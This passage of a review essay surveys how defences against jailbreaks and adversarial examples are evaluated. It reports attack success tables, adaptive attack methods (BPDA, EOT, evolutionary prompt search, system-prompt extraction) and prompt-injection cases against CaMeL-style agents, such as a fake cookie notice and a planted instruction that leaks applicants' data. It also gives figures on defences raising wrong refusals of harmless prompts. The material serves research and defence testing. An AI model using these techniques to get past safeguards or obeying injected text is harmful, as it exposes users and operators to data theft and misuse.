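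The tests used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set for jailbreaks. In the static test, each request got one fixed prompt. In the adaptive test, a third model, Mistral-7B, wrote a prompt, received the reply and a success-or-failure result, and tried again, up to ten times. Further tests used the markers alone (a method called spotlighting) and a reminder alone. The table shows the share of requests for which the attack succeeded.

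| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both layers | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

These results give both sides some support. Using both layers lowered the persistent attacker's success rate by 29 percentage points on Qwen and 36 on Llama, a useful reduction for a defence that needs no training and very little extra computation. But 45% is much higher than 9.7%, and the static test would also have misled anyone choosing between the two simpler defences for Llama. They look equally good against fixed prompts, but spotlighting fails almost twice as often against repeated attempts.

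The results also show how much the layers overlap. If the markers and the reminder worked independently on Qwen, using both would let through about $34.0 \times \frac{20.3}{34.0} \times \frac{23.3}{34.0} \approx 13.9\%$ of the fixed prompts. The actual figure was 18.3%, hardly better than the markers alone. Both rely on the model following an added instruction, so a prompt that makes it ignore one may well make it ignore the other. The check on the answer works differently, and it brought the figure down to 9.7%.

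A badly placed layer can even stop the others from working. In an earlier version, a classifier flagged the prompts that were risky enough to need protection. It did not flag 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

The defence also makes the models less useful. Bayoumi and colleagues gave them 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Qwen refused 19.6% of these with the defence and 9.6% without it, while Llama refused 25.6% with it and 8.0% without. Ordinary users would see fewer wrong refusals, since the prompts were chosen to provoke them, but a company would still have to decide whether the protection justified the extra refusals.

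Bayoumi and colleagues call their attacker adaptive, but it doesn't know which defence it faces and can learn about it only from the replies. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen with both layers, the attacker succeeded with 48 when it could read the replies and 41 when it knew only that it had failed, so most of its advantage came from having more attempts. An adaptive attacker as Athalye and colleagues defined it in 2018 would design the attack around the two layers, and might do considerably better than 45%.

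*DefenseComposer* (2026) includes a test closer to that definition, on combinations of defences against prompt injection. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. Attacks written for the complete combination succeeded 8% of the time against one pair of defences and 11% against another, although the attacker could try no more than five versions. They also succeeded 8% of the time against a stack of four defences, and the agent did its ordinary work less well with that stack than with the better pair. Two layers were therefore worth having in this test, but adding two more gave no further protection against an attacker who knew about them.

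Nasr and colleagues are more pessimistic about stacking detectors. Their attacks on single detectors succeeded between 71% and more than 90% of the time, and also got past several guardrails combined. The team still recommends detectors as a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. So there is less disagreement about what companies should install than about what a paper may claim. A detector that blocks careless attackers may be worth including in a product, but its developers can't call it robust on that basis.

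Rando and colleagues have a different worry about layered defences, which is that complicated systems with secret parts are hard for outsiders to test and reproduce. They accept that such systems have protected users from harmful content. But a company may be safer for now while everyone, including the company, understands less about why.

### When has an author tested enough?

Some critics object mainly to reviewers being able to ask for adaptive attacks without limit, rather than to the attacks themselves. An attack paper needs to show only that one attack works, whereas a defence paper has to address every attack. Eykholt and colleagues say that reviewers often suspect, without evidence, that a defence was poorly tested. Authors usually can't run enough new experiments during the review period to satisfy these reviewers, so the paper is rejected.

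They give two examples from ICLR 2020. In the first, a reviewer dismissed a defence as a clever form of gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model. The reviewer thought the defence had only made it "harder to design attacks". In the second, a reviewer told the authors to follow community guidelines and run adaptive attacks. The authors replied that they already had and asked how to design a stronger attack, but got no answer.

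The second case looks unfair as Eykholt and colleagues tell it. The first is less clear, because a reviewer can have good reason to suspect gradient masking before anyone has built the attack. Eykholt and colleagues don't judge whether either defence worked, and two cases are too few to show how common the problem is. They also counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only four on defences at IEEE S&P and USENIX Security in 2023. Without knowing how many papers of each kind the conferences received, we can't tell whether reviewers were too harsh or there were few good defences.

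Reviewers could ask for more attacks on a language model than on an image classifier, as Rando and colleagues explain. An attack on a classifier can usually change each pixel only up to a fixed limit, so authors and reviewers at least agree on which attacks count. An attack on a language model can be any text. It also isn't always clear what should count as a success, since a model that repeats a harmful passage on request has produced harmful text but revealed no new weakness.

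Finding the worst attack has also become harder. With images, a program can follow the gradient, and for years such programs found better attacks than people could. Rando and colleagues say that people still find better attacks than programs do when the input is text. Many of the attacks people find use role-play, persuasion or long conversations, so an author can't just download the strongest attack and run it.

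Some experiments that reviewers might want are also impractical. To study a model sabotaged through its training data, researchers would ideally retrain it without the sabotage, but a single training run of a large model can cost millions of dollars. Companies update their models without announcing it, so an author who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different model.

Rando and colleagues want researchers who aim at scientific understanding to choose narrower problems with precise rules, such as the limit on pixel changes once used for images. They don't conclude that reviewers should ask for less. Narrower problems would partly answer the objection, because reviewers would know which attacks a paper has to cover. They wouldn't help someone who wants to protect a real chatbot, whose users can type whatever they like.

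The burden also falls unevenly. Nasr and colleagues, who came from several organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected group of tests, the participants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated search. A doctoral student can't organise a competition on that scale. If reviewers expected one, they would in effect reserve the subject for large companies and the few academics who are skilled at breaking defences.

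But a serious test can require far fewer resources. Bayoumi and colleagues ran all eight of their ten-attempt experiments in about 165 hours, or roughly a week, with the attacking and defended models on a single consumer graphics card. Automated attacks also need fewer resources than they used to. In a 2021 phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, four teams got all ten of their pages past all seven detectors. The winners needed 320 queries and a lot of expertise in how web pages work, while the fourth team used 9,982 queries, apparently with little human effort. Automation can therefore make up for some missing expertise, at least where attackers can easily make many queries.

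These less demanding tests don't settle how much testing is enough, but reviewers could make their demands fairer by naming the weakness they suspect and explaining why the existing tests would miss it. For example, a reviewer might point out that the attacker never tried to fool the output check, which the authors could then test. The objection that stronger attacks may exist applies to every defence tested by experiment, so on its own it doesn't tell the authors what to test.

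### Publishing before an idea is mature

Few defences work well in their first version. AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers published at IEEE S&P in 2023, had flaws, but its developers worked with the people who attacked it and improved it after publication. Eykholt and colleagues argue that these improvements might not have happened if reviewers had rejected the paper. They also worry that researchers will stop working on defences if they expect every new idea to be met with suspicion.

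Apruzzese and colleagues want a "just culture", in which people learn from mistakes instead of looking for someone to blame. They examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, and only 51% came with public code. They suspect that some authors withhold their code because they fear criticism. If so, harsh reviewing could make defences harder to check. They cite DeepSec, a platform for testing the security of models, as an example of a better outcome. After it was published, its evaluation turned out to be flawed. Outsiders found some of the flaws because its developers had released the code, and the conference kept the paper in its proceedings.

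Both cases depended on somebody checking the work, and most published defences never get that much attention. They also support releasing code more than they support accepting strong claims, since nobody needed an exaggerated claim to learn from DeepSec or AI-Guardian. Eykholt and colleagues themselves say the field should not publicise papers that make false promises of security.

A paper on an early idea can still merit publication if it offers a new mechanism, a surprising result or a useful measurement. Its authors would have to say that they don't know whether the idea survives an informed attacker. The paper may then get less attention, and reviewers may reject it if they find the remaining claim too small. But the next researcher would have a fair description of what is left to do.

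### What a narrower claim looks like

An abstract might say, in a sentence invented for this example:

> Our layered defence makes language models robust to jailbreaks.

No experiment could support that. The results of Bayoumi and colleagues, who claim nothing so broad and say that none of the defences they tested is close to robust, would support something like this:

> We tested the defence against users who want harmful answers. They can send prompts and read replies, but cannot see the model's weights, its scores or the developer's instructions, and do not know which defence is in place. They use Mistral-7B to write and revise their prompts, and have ten attempts per request. The defence reduced their success rate on 300 harmful requests from 74.3% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the rate on the same requests from 47.7% to 11.7%. The defence roughly doubled wrong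 refusals on Qwen and tripled them on Llama, in a test designed to provoke them. We did not test attackers who know the design or have more attempts.

When a paper limits its claim to attackers who make at most ten attempts, readers can see who the attacker is and what drawbacks the protection has. Breaking the defence on the fiftieth attempt does not refute that claim, and a reviewer who asks for a test with fifty attempts is asking for evidence of a different one. The reviewer may still ask why a real attacker would stop at ten.

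Each limit on the attacker needs its own justification. A company could enforce a limit of ten attempts by suspending accounts, though an attacker might open new ones. It could hide the weights of a model that runs only on its own servers, but anyone can download Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and practise on a private copy. The attacker's ignorance of the defence is the hardest limit to justify, because anyone can read the paper that describes the defence.

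Apruzzese and colleagues had much the same discussion with a reviewer of their own paper. The reviewer accepted defences that hold against attackers who can only send queries, but not ones that work only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues called this view legitimate, but thought it "unfair" to reject a paper merely because its attacker lacks perfect knowledge, as long as the authors can show that such attackers are likely in practice.

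The two positions are compatible for most of the rewritten claim. A reviewer could accept an attacker who sees only text, and even the limit of ten attempts if the authors explain who would enforce it. Bayoumi and colleagues could remove the assumption that the attacker doesn't know the defence by describing both layers to the attacking model and rerunning the experiment, which would take about another week on the same graphics card.

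## The case for guarantees instead of attack tests

Reviewers who demand adaptive attacks and critics who accept weaker ones both judge a defence by attacking it. Other researchers think this can never be enough. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that one attack's failure does not show that others would fail, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed robust. They prefer provably robust classifiers. Some prompt injection researchers similarly prefer software whose design rules out certain harms even when an attack fools the model.

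### How randomised smoothing certifies a label

A certified classifier gives an image a label and, where it can, a guarantee that no change up to a stated size would alter that label. Randomised smoothing makes such a classifier, $g$, out of an ordinary one, $f$. To label an image $x$, the program adds random noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

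The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently for each pixel value.

Suppose $f$ gives the winning label to a share $p$ of the noisy copies, where $p$ is more than half. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case over every possible $f$. After the shift, the winning label still gets at least a share

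$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve and $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This share stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius $R$ is about 1.16. Every image within that distance of $x$ gets the same label as $x$, whatever attack produced the image.

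Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues therefore used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on $p$. They set the confidence at 99.9%, so on average at most ten out of 10,000 certificates would be false.

Like a static test, this procedure estimates an average from a sample. But the developers choose the noise, and the theorem turns the average over that noise into a statement about every attack within the radius.

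### How much the certificate covers

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each radius, the table shows the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, the share of images it labelled correctly with a certificate of at least that radius, and the noise level that worked best.

| Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Correct and certified | Noise ($\sigma$) |
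|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These radii are small. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on a 256-level scale. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can change each value by less than one step. The limit of 0.031 per value, at which a picture still looks the same to a person, allows a total distance of about 12 for such an image, four times the largest radius in the table.

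More noise allows larger radii but also hides what is in the picture, which lowers accuracy. Adding copies increases the radius only slowly, since even 100,000 unanimous votes give a radius of just under $4\sigma$. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while a plain prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

Later papers report much better figures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 81% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3.0, compared with 29% for an earlier method. It measures distance by adding up the changes, so these radii are not comparable with the ones above. It also calculates how noise affects a simplified, locally linear version of the model. Cohen and colleagues' proof needs no such simplification, so a reviewer should ask whether the new certificates hold for the real model.

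A larger radius would still not cover other kinds of attack. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) note in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* that the usual limit on the size of a change does not describe an attacker who puts a visible patch on an image or replaces the image altogether.

### The Shadow Attack

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed that an attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong label. Their Shadow Attack makes changes that are large in total but hard to notice, because they are smooth and mostly lighten or darken areas without altering the colours. It searches for a change that makes the classifier give the image and its noisy copies the same wrong label, which the classifier then certifies. In one example, a classifier labelled a black swan as a hook.

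The stronger version of the attack worked on every test image for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, the average certified radius was 0.65 for attack images and 0.47 for natural ones, so the attack images looked safer. Ghiasi and colleagues say this held in general, but in their ImageNet results it held only at the lowest noise level, where the radii were 0.31 and 0.30. At the two higher levels, attack images had smaller radii than natural ones (0.38 against 0.61, and 0.64 against 1.04).

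They also attacked CROWN-IBP, a method that uses no sampling. It calculates, layer by layer, how far a model's output could move if an attacker changed each pixel value by up to a fixed amount. On eight larger models, with a limit of eight steps per pixel value, an average of 33% of attack images received a certificate for a wrong label, compared with 29% of natural images that received one for the correct label.

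The certificates were still valid, so the Shadow Attack doesn't refute the theorem. A certificate means only that small changes to the submitted image won't alter its label. The label may still be wrong, and someone may have altered the image before submitting it. The attack is therefore a serious problem for anyone who treats a certificate as a sign that an image is genuine.

### Separating instructions from data

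A limit on the size of a change is less useful for language models, because a prompt injection can be any text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) instead presents CaMeL, a system designed to limit what an agent can do after reading an injection.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it handles a request such as "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting":

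1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the name of the document, fetches the document and sends it.
2. A quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name. It can't use any tools, and the privileged model never sees its answers.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and with who may read it.
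4. Before the program uses a tool, a security policy checks the tags. If Bob's address came from an untrusted source, the policy can block the email or ask the user to approve it.

Simon Willison, a software developer, had proposed the split between two models in 2023. The split alone does not stop someone who can write in the notes from replacing Bob's address with their own. The tags and policies are meant to prevent this.

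Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the main guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add an action that the program didn't already contain. If the program has no step that sends email, an injection can't make it send any. The guarantee also covers injections that nobody has thought of yet, which a detector or a specially trained model may miss.

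An attacker can still misuse the actions in the program. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, but without security policies. Their programs included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. Two checks they added failed against some versions of their attacks.

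The design also cannot help a user who lets untrusted text determine what the agent does. If the user asks an agent to pay whatever bill is in a file, and an attacker replaces the file, the agent will pay the attacker. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) write in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's developers place this case outside their threat model.

### The cost in completed tasks

The privileged model has to plan without seeing the data, which makes some tasks difficult and others impossible. Policies also block some legitimate actions. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. Without policies, it completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With policies, it completed 37.5% with each model, and every attack failed in the runs that finished.

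Other tests found similar or larger losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reports that about 1% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded and that it completed about 13% of tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 2.5% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL and 7.5% against PromptArmor, another defence, but CaMeL completed 27.5% of tasks and PromptArmor 90%. Many companies would choose PromptArmor on those figures, even though it lacks CaMeL's guarantee.

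The loss in performance is smaller with better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on a set of multi-step professional tasks. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Foerster and colleagues report that their agents keep up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but this counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. The figure for a single attempt is 28%.

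### A filter that stopped every recorded leak

A much simpler design can also give a guarantee, though a narrow one. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets into the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) of a chatbot running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The secrets were an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. A second copy of Gemini tried to extract them, sending ten attacks per round and building on the ones that came closest.

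The team ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. One had no defence, and five had a single defence in the prompt or on the input. Another had only an output filter, ordinary application code that checks each response before the user sees it. The last two combined all the prompt and input defences, one with the output filter and one without.

Only the two configurations with the filter had no leaks in up to 500 rounds. The five single defences without it each had a near-total leak, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277. The combination without the filter leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks but never a complete secret, since its worst leak scored 0.10 and one complete secret scores 0.30. That is a better result than the paper's claim that every defence relying on the model "eventually broke" suggests.

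Deep and colleagues describe the filter in two ways. In their list of defences, they say it blocks any response containing substrings of the system prompt, but in their discussion they say it looks for known secret values. Their scoring program also looks for exact text: the secrets, the chatbot's name and any seven consecutive words from the prompt. If the first description is right, the filter blocks nearly everything the program would count as a leak, so a score of zero was almost inevitable.

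The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the filter, although it describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. Whichever number is right, a reviewer could learn nearly as much by reading the filter's code. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring program miss a secret that the model paraphrases or encodes. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, a security-testing company that the paper recommends.

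The result supports using such a filter to stop a chatbot from repeating a password word for word, but not to prevent harms that developers can't list as text in advance. Dangerous instructions can take endless forms, and a misleading summary may contain no forbidden words at all. Code can check whether a payment goes to an approved account, as a CaMeL policy might, but only if somebody has decided which accounts to approve.

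### What reviewers should ask of a guarantee

A reviewer can start by asking what harm users fear and whether an attacker could cause it without violating the guarantee. The Shadow Attack does this to certified classifiers. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness may create security risks. Authors can reduce that danger by attacking their own system in ways the guarantee doesn't cover, as Foerster and colleagues did with the fake cookie notice.

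The reviewer also needs to know whether the guarantee holds for the program people will run. Garby and colleagues found two ways in which CaMeL can leak secrets despite its tags. One arises when a program changes a variable only if an account balance is below some threshold. If the balance is higher, the program skips the change and CaMeL leaves the variable marked as public, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the balance. The other arises when code outside the interpreter retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal that secret bit by bit.

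CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is sound. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter and used the proof checker Lean to verify its security theorems. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. The proof still depends on developers labelling data sources correctly, and it allows the model to mark some untrusted data as acceptable when it writes its plan. Both successful attacks were versions of the replaced payment file and relied on this exception.

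A guarantee for one component may also fail when developers combine several components. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent treated the instruction as data, but the second included it in a request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. On a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time, so an attack test alone could easily have missed the flaw. The researchers fixed it by sending instructions and data through separate channels.

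Proofs about classifiers face a similar problem, because they assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) presents attacks that exploit rounding errors to violate certificates. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022), another team reports that it could not reproduce the first paper's attack on randomised smoothing, and suggests that the attackers had not estimated the smoothed classifier's labels with enough confidence. It still proposes a version of smoothing whose proof takes rounding into account.

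## What an adaptive evaluation requires

Few defences come with a proof, and even those need attacks on whatever the proof leaves out. For most papers, the evidence is a list of attacks that failed, and its value depends on how the authors chose and ran them. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues give detailed advice for image classifiers. Together with later work on language models, they suggest a procedure of nine steps:

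1. Freeze the defence, including its training and every setting.
2. State the threat model.
3. Run the attack on the undefended model, to make sure that it works at all.
4. Find out why existing attacks fail on the defended model.
5. Write an attack objective that targets that reason.
6. Vary the method and the budget until more effort stops helping.
7. Count an input as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it.
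8. Check the scoring by hand.
9. Report how much usefulness the defence costs.

Carlini and colleagues offer a checklist but warn authors and reviewers not to follow it blindly. They think a completely useless defence could satisfy every item, and they point out that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not satisfy them all.

### Testing the attack first

Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of inputs to a defended model. The defence may work, or the attack may have a bug. If the same attack succeeds on 95% of inputs to the undefended model, a simple bug is unlikely. If it fails there too, we can't conclude anything about the defence from the 2%.

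A defence often includes changes that have nothing to do with security, such as an extra layer that repairs a side effect. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing only the protective parts and attacking what remains. If the model still looks robust, the remaining changes are probably interfering with the attack. Authors who invent a new attack should also test it on defences that others have broken, or on a model they have deliberately weakened, because it is easy to design an attack that never works.

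The attack has to cover the whole defence as users would run it. Carlini and colleagues want authors to release the exact model they tested, with a single command that runs the full defence on an input. They allow the defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out from the model's outputs. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

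### Gradient masking and how to get past it

Most attacks on image classifiers use a loss function $L(x,y)$, which is large when the classifier gives image $x$ a label other than the correct one, $y$. The attack repeatedly changes the image a little in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{normalize}(\nabla_{x} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{Proj}$ brings the image back within the permitted limit if a step has taken it outside. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent, or PGD.

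PGD fails if the gradient is useless, even when the classifier has plenty of adversarial examples, a problem called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence's design can cause it. Some defences include an operation that has no useful derivative. Others make random choices, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. A third group chains so many calculations together that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

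For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the classifier. Pixels at 0.42 and 0.43 both become 0.4. A tiny change makes no difference to the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. But a pixel at 0.46 becomes 0.5, which may be enough to change the label. Someone who ran only PGD would miss this and report that the classifier is robust.

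Athalye and colleagues' remedy is the Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. A program computes a gradient in two passes, a forward pass that produces the output and a backward pass that works out how each part of the input affected it. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone and replaces the troublesome operation in the backward pass with a smooth approximation. If the defence applies an operation $g$ that returns nearly the same image, the attacker can pretend in the backward pass that $g$ does nothing:

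$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(\hat{x})}.$$

In the rounding example, the attacker computes the classifier's slope at 0.4 and finds, say, that a higher value would raise the loss. The attack then keeps increasing the pixel until it rounds to 0.5. Because the gradient is only approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in the forward pass as well made the attack completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another.

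For defences that make random choices, they use Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. If a defence rotates each image by a random angle, the gradient for one angle may be misleading for the next. The attacker therefore draws $n$ random values $r_1, \dots, r_n$ from the same distribution as the defence and averages the gradients:

$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{\nabla_x L(x,y;r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x L(x,y;r_n)}{n}.$$

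Here $L(x,y;r)$ is the loss when the defence draws the value $r$. Following this average leads to an image that fools the classifier at most angles. A huge number of possible random values may therefore give little protection, since an image that works for a moderate sample of them will often work for the rest. As a simple check, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random values and attacking the defence without its randomness. If the attack still fails, something is probably wrong with the attack. Once it succeeds, evaluators can bring the randomness back gradually and see whether the success rate falls.

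When the problem is a long chain of calculations, the attacker can search over another variable, $z$, instead of the image $x$. Athalye and colleagues write the image as $x = h(z)$ and choose $h$ so that the defence's loop, $g$, leaves the image unchanged, meaning $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker can then leave out the loop and compute the gradient through the classifier and $h$.

Some attacks don't use the defended model's gradients. They use the model's scores to estimate which way to change the input, search along the boundary between two labels, or start from adversarial examples made for a similar, undefended model. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying all three, partly because a gradient attack that does worse than these attacks suggests that the defence is masking its gradients.

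### An objective that measures success

A usable gradient helps only if the attack optimises the right objective. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. But the team found that in many papers in the field, researchers reuse an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one.

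"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" recommends a consistent loss function, meaning one for which a higher loss always makes for a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss function, even a perfect search may end in an attack that fails. Suppose an attacker has to fool both a classifier and a detector, each with a score that is positive when the attack fools it. An attack that maximises the sum of the scores will prefer 10 and −1 (a sum of 9) to 1 and 1 (a sum of 2), although only the second pair fools both. Maximising the lower of the two scores would select the second pair.

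Tramèr and colleagues also often got past detectors by altering an image until one of the network's inner layers represented it much like an ordinary image they had chosen from a different class. A detector that relies on this representation will tend to accept the altered image along with the ordinary one.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" describes attacks on thirteen defences, all simpler than the attacks in the papers that proposed those defences. The team began with plain gradient descent and added complexity only when that failed, since simple attacks are easier to diagnose. Many elaborate defences turned out to depend on one or two components, so attacking those was enough. To find them, the team read each paper and its code, listed reasons the defence might fail, and revised the list after every attempt. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences,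 and the team concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated part of the evaluation with a program called AutoAttack. It runs two new versions of PGD, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only query access to the model. Users don't have to choose step sizes or other settings, so authors can't weaken the test by choosing them badly. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers.

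Tramèr and colleagues argued that a fixed set of automated attacks isn't enough, so people still need to design attacks by hand. A reviewer of their paper had mentioned AutoAttack and asked why they hadn't used query-based attacks on all thirteen defences, according to the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published. They replied that such attacks routinely fail, for example against randomised defences, and called AutoAttack a strong non-adaptive baseline. The reviewer wrote that the comparison was now much clearer.

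It is also easy to build a bad defence that AutoAttack can't break. If a model already resists FAB and Square Attack, adding a rounding step that masks its gradients makes both versions of PGD fail too, although anyone who knows about the rounding can use BPDA. AutoAttack is therefore an easy way for authors to discover that a defence is weak, but they should still ask why the attacks failed when the result is good.

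### Counting the best attack on each input

Counting every input on which at least one attack succeeds also shows which attacks are worth running. The table gives an example with three attacks on the same ten inputs.

| Attack | Succeeds on inputs | Success rate | New inputs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 4 | 40% | 4 |
| B | 4 to 6 | 30% | 2 |
| C | 7 and 8 | 20% | 2 |

Together the attacks break eight of the ten inputs, so the paper should report 80%. Attack C has the lowest success rate, but leaving it out would lower the total to 60%. A fourth attack that succeeded on inputs 1 to 5 would have the highest success rate but would not raise the total. This is why Carlini and colleagues see little point in running several nearly identical attacks.

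The difference can be large. He and colleagues report average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% across six adaptive attacks on their own defence. If no two attacks succeeded on the same case, an attacker who always picked the right one would succeed in 17.5% and 22.5% of cases. The true figures may be much lower, because the successes may overlap, but we can't calculate them from the averages alone.

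In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li had three leading language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. Together, the three found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one did alone.

The number of steps or queries an attack is allowed matters as much as the variety of attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate rises, which would show that the attack had not converged. With the usual limits on pixel changes, gradient attacks mostly converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but query-based attacks can need more than 100,000. Authors should also report all attack settings so that readers can judge how far they adapted the attack to the defence.

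### Searching for words

Attacks on language models need a different kind of search, because an attacker can't make a word slightly larger. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop with four steps:

1. Propose some candidate attacks.
2. Run them on the defended system and score the results.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the way of producing new ones, and start again.

Nasr and colleagues built four versions of this loop. The gradient version treats words as points in a continuous space, estimates which direction would help the attack, and then looks for real text near the new point. This works poorly, since a small change in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. It can also take many queries. GCG, a widely used attack of this type, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, to find a string of only 20 tokens (pieces of text such as words or parts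 of words). The researchers generally recommend the other three versions, which work with text directly.

In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model suggests attacks and receives a score for each, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely. The evolutionary search version keeps a population of attacks and uses a language model to rewrite the better ones. For defences that use a detector, Nasr and colleagues also gave this search the detector's confidence score, which helps it make progress before any attack has succeeded. In the human version, participants in their competition wrote and revised the attacks.

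For each defence, the team chose a version of the attack that they expected to work well, and most of the twelve defences failed more than 90% of the time. They consider a defence not robust if it fails against any version. They also assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. Authors who test with little computing power can only make a narrower claim, by plotting the attack's success rate against the number of attempts, as *GPT-Red* (2026) does for an attacking model that can query its target repeatedly.

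### Checking the score by hand

An automated search for attacks may earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Nasr and colleagues point out that models used as graders are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, so they checked every successful attack by hand to make sure that none had merely fooled the grader.

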